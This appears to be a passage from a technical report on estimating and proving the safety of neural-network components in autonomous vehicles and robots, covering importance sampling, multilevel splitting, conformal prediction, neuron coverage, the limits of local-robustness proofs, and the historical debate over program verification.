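The method goes wrong when the tester concentrates on the wrong danger. Suppose the car also fails on one ordinary trip in 10,000, so the true rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the tester puts glare into all but one of the 10,000 trips. The single ordinary trip will almost certainly pass, so the estimate will again be 10⁻⁵, eleven times too low, and a tester who runs only one campaign will have no warning of the error. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning correct on average over many campaigns, but only because the ordinary trip fails in roughly one campaign in 10,000, and that failure gets a weight of about 10,000, which brings the estimated failure rate near 1.

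*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare outputs from a language model. The method alters the model's weights so that a rare kind of output becomes common, then samples from the altered model. Each sample is weighted by P(x)/q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If a few samples begin to dominate during training, the altered model is held closer to the original. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. After training, it needed only 128 samples per estimate for the smaller of the two models tested. The estimates are rough, with a 95th-percentile error across repeated runs that averaged 1.2 powers of ten (a factor of about 16),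 but they are accurate enough for a decision that depends on whether a risk is nearer 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸.

The most complete application to driving comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes simulated traffic built from recordings of human drivers. At each moment, the program picks out the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more probable. Each step has a correction for this change, and the whole trip is weighted by the product of those corrections. *Part II* tests Autoware.Universe, a widely used open-source driving system. About 3,500 laps of a simulated town took 936 hours on rented servers, and the estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

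A crash every 330 miles is not rare, though, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a car as safe as a human driver. The program also judges which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. Faults peculiar to the software may therefore lie in situations that the method does not make more common, as happened with ordinary trips in the glare example. The background traffic crashes 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the Michigan records, partly because Liu and colleagues adjusted the frequency of human errors in the simulation until its crashes matched real statistics.

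*TeraSim* (2025), an earlier report on the same simulator, estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile for Autoware, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio has since halved, more because of a new figure for human drivers (3.00 crashes per million miles, up from 1.86) than because of a change in the estimate for the software. If a safety case claims that the software matches human drivers, the human benchmark needs as much care as the tests.

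Without the reweighting, a search for dangerous situations is falsification, which can find failures but gives no failure rate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut in front of it. When they added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, 2,000 simulations produced no collision, which puts the failure rate in this scenario below 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence. They then trained a program to choose errors that would cause a collision, and it succeeded in 94.6 percent of 300 runs. A second program, which looked for varied and more probable errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so only five count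 against the planner. The zero and the 94.6 percent are consistent, because the random runs measure how often failures happen and the trained program shows that they can happen.

### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling requires the tester to know or learn which conditions lead to failure. Adaptive multilevel splitting finds those conditions by building on runs that came close to failing. It needs a score for how close each run came, such as the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane.

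Suppose the car leaves its lane at 0.67 metres. The tester simulates 1,000 random trips and finds that the worst 100 went at least 0.25 metres off centre, so the probability of going that far is about 0.1. The tester discards the other 900 and copies the worst 100 until there are 1,000 again. The copies then need variety, so the program makes a series of small random changes to the conditions of each one, such as the light or the starting position. It rejects any change that would bring the trip back under 0.25 metres, and it accepts the rest at rates that keep the trips in their natural proportions. The result is a sample of 1,000 trips typical of those that go beyond 0.25 metres. The worst 100 of these set the next level, and the process repeats:

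| Round | Level (metres off centre) | Trips reaching it, of 1,000 | Estimated probability of going this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 100 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.67 (out of lane) | 300 | 0.00003 |

*An invented example of multilevel splitting.*

The failure rate is the product of the fractions, 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁵. If each trip goes through 10 random changes per round, the procedure takes 41,000 simulations. Plain sampling with the same number would probably find one failure or none. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. Each further tenfold drop in the failure rate adds one round, or 10,000 simulations, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many simulations. Four more rounds would reach 3 × 10⁻⁹ with 81,000 simulations in all.

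*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network, 172 of them false and 328 true. Splitting found violations of all 172 false properties and none of the true ones. Plain sampling missed eight of the false ones, even with 10 billion samples each. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

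This is the best evidence that sampling can do much of what a verifier does, but it has two limits. When splitting finds no violation, it returns zero once its running estimate falls below a preset threshold, so a zero does not prove that no violation exists. Webb and colleagues know that the 328 zeros were right because verifiers had proved the properties. They also drew inputs evenly from the permitted range rather than from the traffic the network would meet, so their figures measure how much of the range fails, not how often a car would fail.

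Splitting also needs failures to have near misses around them. The method can follow steering that drifts further off as the fog thickens, but if one pattern of shadows makes an otherwise steady network swerve, trips close to the failure look normal and nothing guides the search towards it. Estimates of this kind also vary from run to run. For importance sampling, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides an estimator whose error has a guaranteed limit, at a stated confidence, for a finite number of samples.

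### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a tester records the largest distance off centre on each of 999 trips, and a further trip comes from the same source. If the order of the 1,000 trips carries no information, a condition called exchangeability, the new trip is equally likely to hold any rank among them. To go further off centre than the 990th of the earlier trips, counting from the smallest distance, it must take one of the top 10 ranks, which has a chance of at most 10 in 1,000. If the 990th trip went 0.52 metres off centre, the tester can say that the new one will stay within 0.52 metres with probability at least 99 percent.

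The conformal method gives a bound of one in 1,000 from 999 safe trips, while the same bound with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995, but the two claims differ. The conformal figure is an average over all the sets of 999 trips that the tester might have collected, including unlucky ones. For 95 percent confidence about the particular system, 999 safe trips support a bound of only about three in 1,000. The conformal method also does not avoid the difficulty of rare failures, because a bound of 10⁻⁹ would still require about a billion trips.

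Conformal prediction is valuable because it works for almost any learned component and needs few runs when the tolerable error is a few percent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a robot that handles a bottle. A learned model predicts the chance of a spill, and a backup controller takes over when the prediction passes a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the robot has at most probability α of accepting an action that would cause a spill.

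Such a switch changes the robot's behaviour, so data from before the switch no longer match what happens afterwards. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) therefore calibrates twice, once to decide when to switch and once on complete runs with the switch in place. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) likewise treats each complete run, with its own random start and disturbances, as a single data point.

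Using complete runs also avoids having to add up the risks from each step. If a bound has up to a 1 percent chance of failing at each of 50 steps, adding the risks guarantees only that the chance of a failure somewhere in the run is at most 50 percent. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) considers both this sum and a tighter bound for the whole run. It uses conformal prediction to bound the error of a learned model of the robot's motion, then passes the model and its error margin to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

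### What the numbers take for granted

All these methods assume that the tests resemble use. Suppose 1 percent of test trips are in fog, but 10 percent of customers' trips are. If the car fails on one foggy trip in 100 and never otherwise, the failure rate is 10⁻⁴ per trip in testing and 10⁻³ in use. The rate is ten times higher in use because fog is ten times as common there. More generally, if no input is more than c times as frequent in use as in the tests, the true failure rate is at most c times the measured one.

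No such limit exists for an input that the tests never include. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating records don't include this mode because nobody regards it as normal use. If that combination sometimes occurs in a new application, the software will fail each time, even though the old and new inputs otherwise match. They therefore require the old and new input distributions to be identical, not merely similar.

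An adversary deliberately breaks this assumption. If one image in a trillion makes the lane keeper swerve, that image adds almost nothing to the failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can put it on a billboard. The probability of failure then depends on the attacker's skill rather than the operational profile. Webb and colleagues accept that their method may be unsuitable here, since the harmful inputs may be too rare for any sampling to find. A proof still holds against attacks that stay within its input set.

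Statistical tests must be independent of one another, a requirement that is easy to overlook. At five images a second, the lane keeper processes 2,995 images in about ten minutes. Ten minutes of good driving doesn't establish a low failure rate, because each image is nearly the same as the one before. The tester has to count whole trips, or stretches of road far enough apart to be independent. Software that remembers earlier inputs raises the same problem. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss a client with 100 million trouble-free hours on an operating system. Those hours would be more than enough if they were independent, but the system keeps its memory from start-up to shut-down, so each such period counts as one test, however long it lasts.

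The count also has to include every failure. If the checking program detects only one failure in ten, the true rate may be ten times the claimed bound. Checking can be the harder part of testing. In Ashmore's experiment it took nearly all the computing time, and the algorithm alone could have run about a million cases a second. The definition of a failure also matters. One of the faults that Liu and colleagues found made the car stop and stay stuck in a roundabout, which endangers other traffic but does not add to a count of crashes unless somebody hits the car.

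Simulation introduces an error that more testing cannot reduce. Suppose a simulator leaves out a kind of glare that causes a failure on one trip in 100,000. A billion safe simulated trips would then support a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁹ failures per trip, while the true rate is at least 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues bypassed the driving software's perception by giving it the exact positions of surrounding vehicles, so their crash rate excludes crashes caused by errors in perceiving those vehicles. They name the gap between simulation and reality as one of the main difficulties. Tests on the real machine can also miss failures if a condition never varies during testing. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

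Finally, the bound applies only to the version that the tester ran. After Liu and colleagues reported the roundabout fault, the Autoware developers fixed it, and the repaired version needs its own estimate. A maker that updates its network every month and wants a bound of 10⁻⁶ would need three million new trips a month. Rerunning the same scenarios does little to reduce that number if the developers have trained the network on the failures from the last round, because success on those scenarios no longer indicates how the network will do on others.

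### Neuron coverage

Some testing of neural networks borrows from ordinary software engineering, where developers measure how much of the code their tests have run. The equivalent for a network is neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates. Neuron coverage does not use an operational profile and does not support any claim about the probability of failure.

Coverage has a clear purpose for ordinary code, because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. But Bensalem and colleagues point out that neurons lack the clear meaning that a program's variables have, so neuron coverage may have nothing to do with the property under test. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the single input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 activates both neurons and gives y = 1. This test achieves 100 percent coverage and satisfies the property y ≥ 0.5, yet the property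 is false, since y is 0 when both inputs are 0.

Covering the neurons of a large network is not much harder. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100 percent of the neurons, and reports that unusual behaviour still appeared after coverage was complete. Researchers responded with finer measures, such as DeepGauge, which divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

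The finer measures have a weak record too. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between the two. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many sets of tests with the number of faults each set revealed. It examined plain neuron coverage, four DeepGauge measures and two measures that compare a test with the training data, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that tests designed to raise coverage uncover fewer defects than a search that follows the network's gradients, the directions in which small input changes affect the output most. However, retraining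 on the failures from the gradient search did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven tests had found, so the two methods seem to expose different weaknesses.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021), however, proposes a measure based on how whole layers of neurons behave together, and reports that across nine networks it correlated substantially with how well a set of tests revealed defects. If that result holds up, the measure could help a developer choose between two sets of tests. It still could not provide a failure rate, because inputs chosen to exercise a network's layers are not a random sample of the inputs the network will receive on the road.

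## Does the proved property match the safety that is wanted?

Neuron coverage is easy to measure but has little connection with safety, and a formally proved property can have the same weakness. A verifier checks whether a network has a narrow, mathematically defined property. Somebody has to derive that property from a goal such as "no collisions", and each step can leave out part of the goal.

### From a hazard to a formula

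*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) works through such a derivation for a network that advises a car on a highway. The network receives 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over the car's next sideways speed and acceleration.

| Link | For the highway adviser | Example of what it can miss |
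|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car crashes while changing lanes | Crashes of other kinds |
| Component requirement | Never suggest a large leftward speed when a vehicle is on the left | A fast vehicle that will be on the left a second later |
| Formula | The mean of the predicted leftward speed stays under a limit | A small chance of a very high speed |
| Input set | All inputs that report a vehicle on the left | A vehicle that the sensors did not detect |

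*The derivation follows Cheng and colleagues; the gaps are illustrations.*

Suppose the network gives an 80 percent chance to staying in lane and a 20 percent chance to moving left at 4 metres per second. The mean leftward speed is 0.8 metres per second, which would satisfy a limit of 1, although one suggestion in five is dangerous. The input set has a more serious gap. If the sensors miss the vehicle on the left, the network receives an input describing an empty lane. The proof doesn't cover that input, so it places no limit on the speed the network can suggest.

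The exercise was still useful because it showed that networks of different sizes trained on the same data behaved very differently, even though Cheng and colleagues had checked that the data contained no such risky manoeuvres. With a vehicle on the left, the highest leftward speed was 0.47 metres per second for one network and 2.11 for another. For the largest network, the verifier ran out of time before it found the maximum, but in about three hours it proved that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. A car moving sideways at that speed crosses a typical lane in little more than a second, so the proof, though correct, would not rule out the crash.

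Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, set out what a complete argument would need. It consists of three statements:

1. The network has property N.
2. Any network with property N, once connected to the code that encodes its inputs and decodes its outputs, has property S.
3. Any component with property S gives the whole program property P.

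Neural network verifiers prove properties of the numbers a network takes in and puts out. The corresponding claim about what those numbers represent can still fail for mundane reasons, a problem Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Suppose an encoder turns "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0. Splitting the proof into a separate case for each value takes a lot of computation, so engineers usually have the verifier check the whole range from 0 to 1. It may then report a violation at 0.5, which has no meaning. This error is on the safe side because a proof for the whole range covers both real values, but it can make a sound network look faulty.

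### Local robustness as a stand-in

Most published proofs skip this derivation and use local robustness, which requires no knowledge of what an image shows. A common choice of input set lets each pixel value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. This leaves out most of the changes that a driver would notice. If the sun brightens the road by 10 percent, a value of 200 becomes 220, a change of 20 steps. Fog and rotation also change many pixels by more than 8 steps. Even the lane keeper's next image is almost certainly outside the set, because the car travels 1.8 metres in the fifth of a second between images and the edges of the lane markings fall on different pixels. Yet the set also contains every combination of small changes to 7,056 values, and nearly all of these look like faint static that no real scene would produce. A network can therefore fail the check because of an image that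 will never occur, and passing does not guarantee that it will handle the next image correctly.

Measuring the change over the whole image also creates a problem, because removing a pedestrian can count as a smaller change than slightly brightening the image. The usual measure squares the change in every value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Suppose a network that brakes for pedestrians uses the lane keeper's camera. A distant pedestrian occupies 6 of the 2,352 pixels, and replacing the pedestrian with empty road changes 18 colour values by 100 steps each. The distance between the two images is √18 × 100, or about 424. Brightening the whole image by a barely visible 8 steps gives a distance of √7,056 × 8 = 672. A set that contains every image within 672 of the original therefore includes the image without the pedestrian, and a certificate for that set would guarantee that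 the network gives the same answer whether the pedestrian is there or not.

### When the answer ought to change

Tramèr and co-authors (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced this failure in a certified network that reads handwritten digits. For 87 percent of the test images, the network's label was correct and was proven to stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then altered digits within that limit, aiming to make people read them as different digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. The network agreed with the human labels on 63 percent of the altered digits, and on only 12 percent of a set altered by hand.

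The proofs correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, but the digit itself had changed into a different one. A limit of 0.4 is very large, though. At 0.5, every digit can become the same uniform grey, so no network could be robust around all the digits and also label them correctly.

Tramèr and co-authors proved that finding a perfect measure of distance would be as hard as solving the original task. Suppose that under some measure, two images of the same digit are always closer together than images of different digits. Anyone with that measure could classify every image correctly without the network, by storing one example of each digit and giving each new image the label of its nearest example.

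Smaller limits reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their own classifier of small photographs, the most robust of its kind at the time, with changes of at most 8 steps in 255, the customary limit. The classifier was wrong on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, then tried to label those 2,629 images. By the team's criterion, 727 no longer showed the object in their label, and in 39 percent of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong answer as the classifier. So for at least 7 percent of the test photographs, the limit allows an image that has lost its original meaning, and a network that kept its answer for every allowed image would be wrong about that one. This figure is rough, because the human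 judges belonged to the team and the photographs are so small that slight changes can redraw an object, and it comes from attacks rather than certificates.

Training can help a network respond correctly when an image is altered so that it shows a different digit. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness when a network is trained at the same time to ignore changes that leave the digit the same and to respond to changes that turn it into another. But the program that earlier work had used to generate the second kind of change often labelled the resulting images incorrectly, so people had to label them. Local robustness was attractive because it seemed to make such human judgements unnecessary.

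### Proofs around selected images

Someone also has to choose the inputs around which the network's decision should stay the same. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that local robustness always fails at some points, so the requirement cannot cover every input. Suppose an image that the network labels "clear road" is gradually blended into one that it labels "obstacle". The label has to switch somewhere along the way, and the network is not robust at that point, however small the permitted change to the image. The switch is harmless if it happens among images that no camera will ever record, but dangerous if it happens in an ordinary street scene. In the paper's worked example, checks at the training points would all succeed for distances below 0.0054, but where one input has the value 0.6946, the classifier is not robust for any distance.

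Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, so engineers approximate it with small regions around the training images. The quality of this approximation depends on the images chosen, and Le and Cao urge people who use verifiers to choose large, varied collections that include data the network was not trained on.

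Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend these proofs but accept much of the criticism. They agree that the usual sets of allowed changes are too weak, because real attackers are not limited to small pixel changes, and also too strong, because few attackers control every pixel. They argue that local robustness is still a minimal requirement, because a network is unfit for a security-critical job if an invisible change can flip its answer. They also argue that certificates end the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a stronger attack.

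This is a good argument for small distances, and it makes failure more informative than success, because failure demonstrates a weakness while a network that passes may still have learned the wrong thing. Mangal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a dog by the tennis ball beside it. Such a classifier could be perfectly robust to small changes in every photograph that contains a ball.

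### Why perception resists specification

For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can write a requirement as a formula, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For camera images, engineers use a network because they have no written rules, and without those rules they also lack a specification. No known formula over pixel values identifies the images that contain a pedestrian. Cheng and colleagues point out that part of a learned component's specification is implicit in its training examples, and a verifier can't check a network against requirements that are only implicit. Traffic signs are hardly easier to specify than pedestrians. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a sign on which somebody has altered the digit 3, and a rule for reading signs would have to state how much a 3 can change before it no longer counts as a 3.

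Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that a change which does not affect a person's decision should not affect the machine's either. They used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to help choose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, and collected data from about 2,000 people who tried to recognise cars in altered images. They measured how much visible information each image had lost, on a scale where 0 means no loss, because the strength of an effect is a poor measure of difficulty. Brightening, for example, helps in a dark image and hurts in a bright one.

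For frost, Hu and colleagues derived two requirements. Up to a loss of 0.84, the component's accuracy should not fall (correctness-preservation). Up to 0.91, the component should keep its answers as consistently as people do (prediction-preservation). Prediction-preservation does not use true labels, so, like local robustness, it can be satisfied by a component whose answers are wrong. Correctness-preservation does use them, but only to compare accuracy with that on clear images, so a component that recognises 70 percent of cars in clear images satisfies it by recognising 70 percent through frost. Both requirements apply to averages, whereas a proof would need a condition that applies to every image. Hu and colleagues checked them by running 13 image classifiers on altered images.

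Other researchers do prove properties over realistic changes by describing each change with a few numbers, as in the rendered-fog study. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that connect images with text. One number, φ, measures the extent of a change in meaning or appearance. The model's label can change only at values of φ where two labels have equal scores, and the method calculates all those values exactly. The label cannot change between neighbouring values, so the result is a complete list of intervals with a label for each.

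The method also reports the share of the range over which the original label stays the same. If the label changes at 70 percent of the range and does not change back, the share is 0.7. This share can be read as a probability of correct behaviour only if every extent of the change is equally likely and the original label is correct. If the model labels a cyclist as a signpost at the start, a share of 1 means that it makes the same mistake over the whole range.

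A learned model can generate images of changes that nobody can describe with a few numbers. Recent methods reconstruct a scene from photographs and render it convincingly from new positions. Researchers don't yet know whether these renderings include everything a camera would record.

### Putting perception errors into the proof

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure how far a perception network's estimates are from the truth and use those errors in a proof about the whole machine, so they don't need to describe images.

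For the lane keeper's car, suppose a perception network estimates the distance from the lane's centre and a simple control law steers by the estimate. The engineer divides the possible distances into narrow bands and collects 100 images in each. If the estimate is in the right band for 95 of the 100, an exact 95 percent confidence interval puts the true rate between about 0.89 and 0.98. The control law and the equations of motion show which bands the car can reach next after each possible estimate. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chance of an outcome over all possible paths, then chooses the values within the intervals that are worst for safety. The result is a nested guarantee:

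with confidence 1 − α, the probability of a safe run is at least 1 − β

Here α has the same meaning as in statistical testing, and β is an upper bound on the risk of each run.

This comes closer to the safety that is wanted than local robustness does. The error is measured against the truth, so a stable but wrong answer counts against the network, and the conclusion concerns where the machine goes. But the bounds can be loose. In Peper and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target despite noisy estimates of its position. The model checker guaranteed success in at least 58 percent of runs, while the agent succeeded in all of its simulated runs under the same conditions. In the second, a camera tracked a small car that had to reach a hilltop within 200 steps. The guarantee was 99.91 percent for both reported starting points, but each put the car less than four steps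 from the goal at its starting speed. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the main limitation. The car's state is only two numbers, yet the model had about 23,000 transitions.

The model also samples the surroundings anew at each step, so errors do not persist. Suppose the perception network is wrong in 5 percent of images. If the errors are independent, the chance that five given consecutive images are all wrong is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If the errors come from fog that spoils every image on one drive in 20, the chance is 5 percent. A safety case that uses this kind of proof would need evidence about how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

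Peper and colleagues address changes in the environment between the original measurements and later use. They collect runs in the new environment and calculate, for each band of states, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. In the first experiment, the overall score was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four sets of runs in the original environment and 0 for all ten altered environments. The separation is clear, but they left out milder alterations because they could not be certain whether those environments still fitted the model. The overall score is also the median over all the bands, so it can be high even when nearly half the bands fit badly. Their theorem covers the most cautious version of the method, not the median.

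### The assumptions behind guarantees

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined what such proofs assume. They studied 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, meaning machines that software controls. Of these, 43 concerned verification, 36 control and 25 checks during operation. They treat an assumption as the bridge between a model and a machine:

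(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real machine has the property)

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees by hand, including assumptions the papers left implicit. They gave each descriptive labels, merged overlapping labels until new papers fitted the scheme, and arrived at 14 types of assumption in four groups. Two people labelled a sample of 10 to 20 percent to check consistency.

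Assumptions about the model itself, such as its structure and accuracy, made up 53.8 percent of the labels, external conditions 19.0 percent, and physical limits 18.7 percent. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5 percent, although missing an obstacle can obviously make a machine unsafe. Safety guarantees relied on perception assumptions less often than performance guarantees did. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare, even when the system included a network. Many safety guarantees held only from a stated set of starting positions, as with the car near the hilltop.

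The percentages depend on judgement. Li and colleagues warn that they may have put some statements about sensors and networks under their broad label for modelling assumptions. Page limits may also explain some omissions, so a topic's absence from a paper doesn't prove that the engineers of a real machine ignored it.

### Do tests escape the problem?

Tests need a criterion of failure too, and a tester who checks only whether an answer survives added frost relies on the same substitute for safety as a verifier's user. But a tester has to judge only the cases that ran, while a verifier needs a rule in advance for infinitely many images. The people who labelled the altered digits worked without a definition of a 3, because they could look at the images one at a time. A test drive can also check directly what was originally wanted, that the car does not hit anything, and its result covers the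 sensors and all the surrounding software. The need for a criterion is therefore a disadvantage for proofs mainly in perception, and much less so where the criterion is already a formula, such as the distance from the lane's centre.

Defenders also argue, with some justification, that proving a property forces people to state their assumptions. A verifier cannot start until somebody supplies an input set, whereas the 3/p rule gives a number for any list of safe trips, however unrepresentative. Some assumptions are also easy to monitor once written down. Li and colleagues cite a controller whose safety proof requires that no more than k of any m consecutive measurements go missing. A short program can count the missing measurements during operation and hand over to a backup before the count exceeds k.

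The survey suggests that this discipline often does not extend to the camera, where it matters most for a learned system. No simple counter can detect whether today's images resemble those used in the proof. The check by Peper and colleagues partly fills this gap, but it compares estimates with true positions, which somebody must first measure in the new environment. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state minimum detection rates for safety-critical objects and limits on sensor noise and delay, and show how the guarantee weakens as these bounds loosen. A minimum detection rate for pedestrians is a claim about how often the system detects them on real roads, so the evidence for it has to come from tests.

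## When does "proof" inspire more confidence than it has earned?

The assumptions behind a proof often need support from tests, but a reader who sees the word "proof" may not look for assumptions. Computer scientists argued about this danger decades before anyone verified a neural network. They have since seen how verified software fails in practice, which gives a better idea of how much trust a proof deserves.

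### The dispute over verified programs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that formal verification would never do much to raise confidence in a program. They began with mathematics, where a published proof does not settle whether a theorem is true. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. This process exposes errors, sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw.

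Nobody scrutinizes the proof that a program meets its specification, because it is too long and dull to read. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line routine to an automatic verifier and, hours later, gets back 20,000 lines of deduction and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer has to accept the message on faith or ignore it. De Millo and colleagues thought faith was dangerous because designers who feel sure that a structure is right tend to remove the redundancy that would have contained a failure, which they called the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had already made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because they reasoned that verified programs should not have any.

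Several readers answered in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of letters to the same journal. Leslie Lamport wrote that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is correct, and he compared accepting a program because it works on a few test cases to accepting a theorem of geometry because it holds in a few diagrams. Another correspondent, who worked on verification, pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, yet programmers had learned to trust compilers. This correspondent conceded that a proof cannot show that the specification is what the users wanted, so verified programs can be expected to fail like employees who follow every rule to the letter, for example by sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody told them not to. Harvey Abramson, who sided with De Millo and colleagues, asked how the verifier itself would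 be checked, since few people would be reassured by a verifier that had approved its own code.

De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program of any size. The compilers and operating-system software described below show that they were wrong. They also expected every change to a program to mean starting the proof again. The correspondent replied that, for ordinary programs, the proofs of unchanged subroutines carry over. A retrained network may have no unchanged parts, but its verifier runs unattended, so starting again takes computing time but little human effort. Their point about readers has held up better, because nobody reads the thousands of subproblems in a proof about a neural network, and nobody can read the network either. In a later note on *Letter to the Editor* (1979), his contribution to the exchange, Lamport credited them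 with "excellent observations". But he complained that they had presented a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a naive view of verification that only its least realistic supporters held.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made a more basic objection. Deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process whose behavior can only be learned by observation. Any proof about what the machine will do therefore needs a premise about the machine, such as that its circuits add correctly. Observation can support this premise but cannot make it certain, so the conclusion is not certain either. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof "is not even a theoretical possibility".

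Ten researchers replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous, and saying that it attacked a claim nobody in the field had made. Fetzer answered that prominent computer scientists, including Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, had in substance made that claim. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called verification useless; his objection was to pursuing it in the false belief that it guarantees performance. By this stage, the two sides disagreed less about what a proof establishes than about whether anyone had claimed more for it.

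Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about idealised models, and they use those theorems to predict eclipses. Paulson asked a colleague what engineers still test in seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) whose functions have all been verified. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, speed and timing, and how the kernel works with other software. They even test verified code, to confirm that it does what they intended. For a safety case, this suggests treating each premise about the machine as a claim that needs its own evidence. The proof's value then depends on how often such premises turn out to be false.

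### How verified software fails

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, which they report in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages are lost. Verdi and IronFleet also have to do this when a computer crashes. The systems range from 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code and proof. To find the bugs, the researchers read the code and specifications, disrupted network and file operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

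| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | None |
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a whole request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when only part of it did |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's framework could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once |

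*Bugs in three verified systems, from Fonseca and colleagues.*

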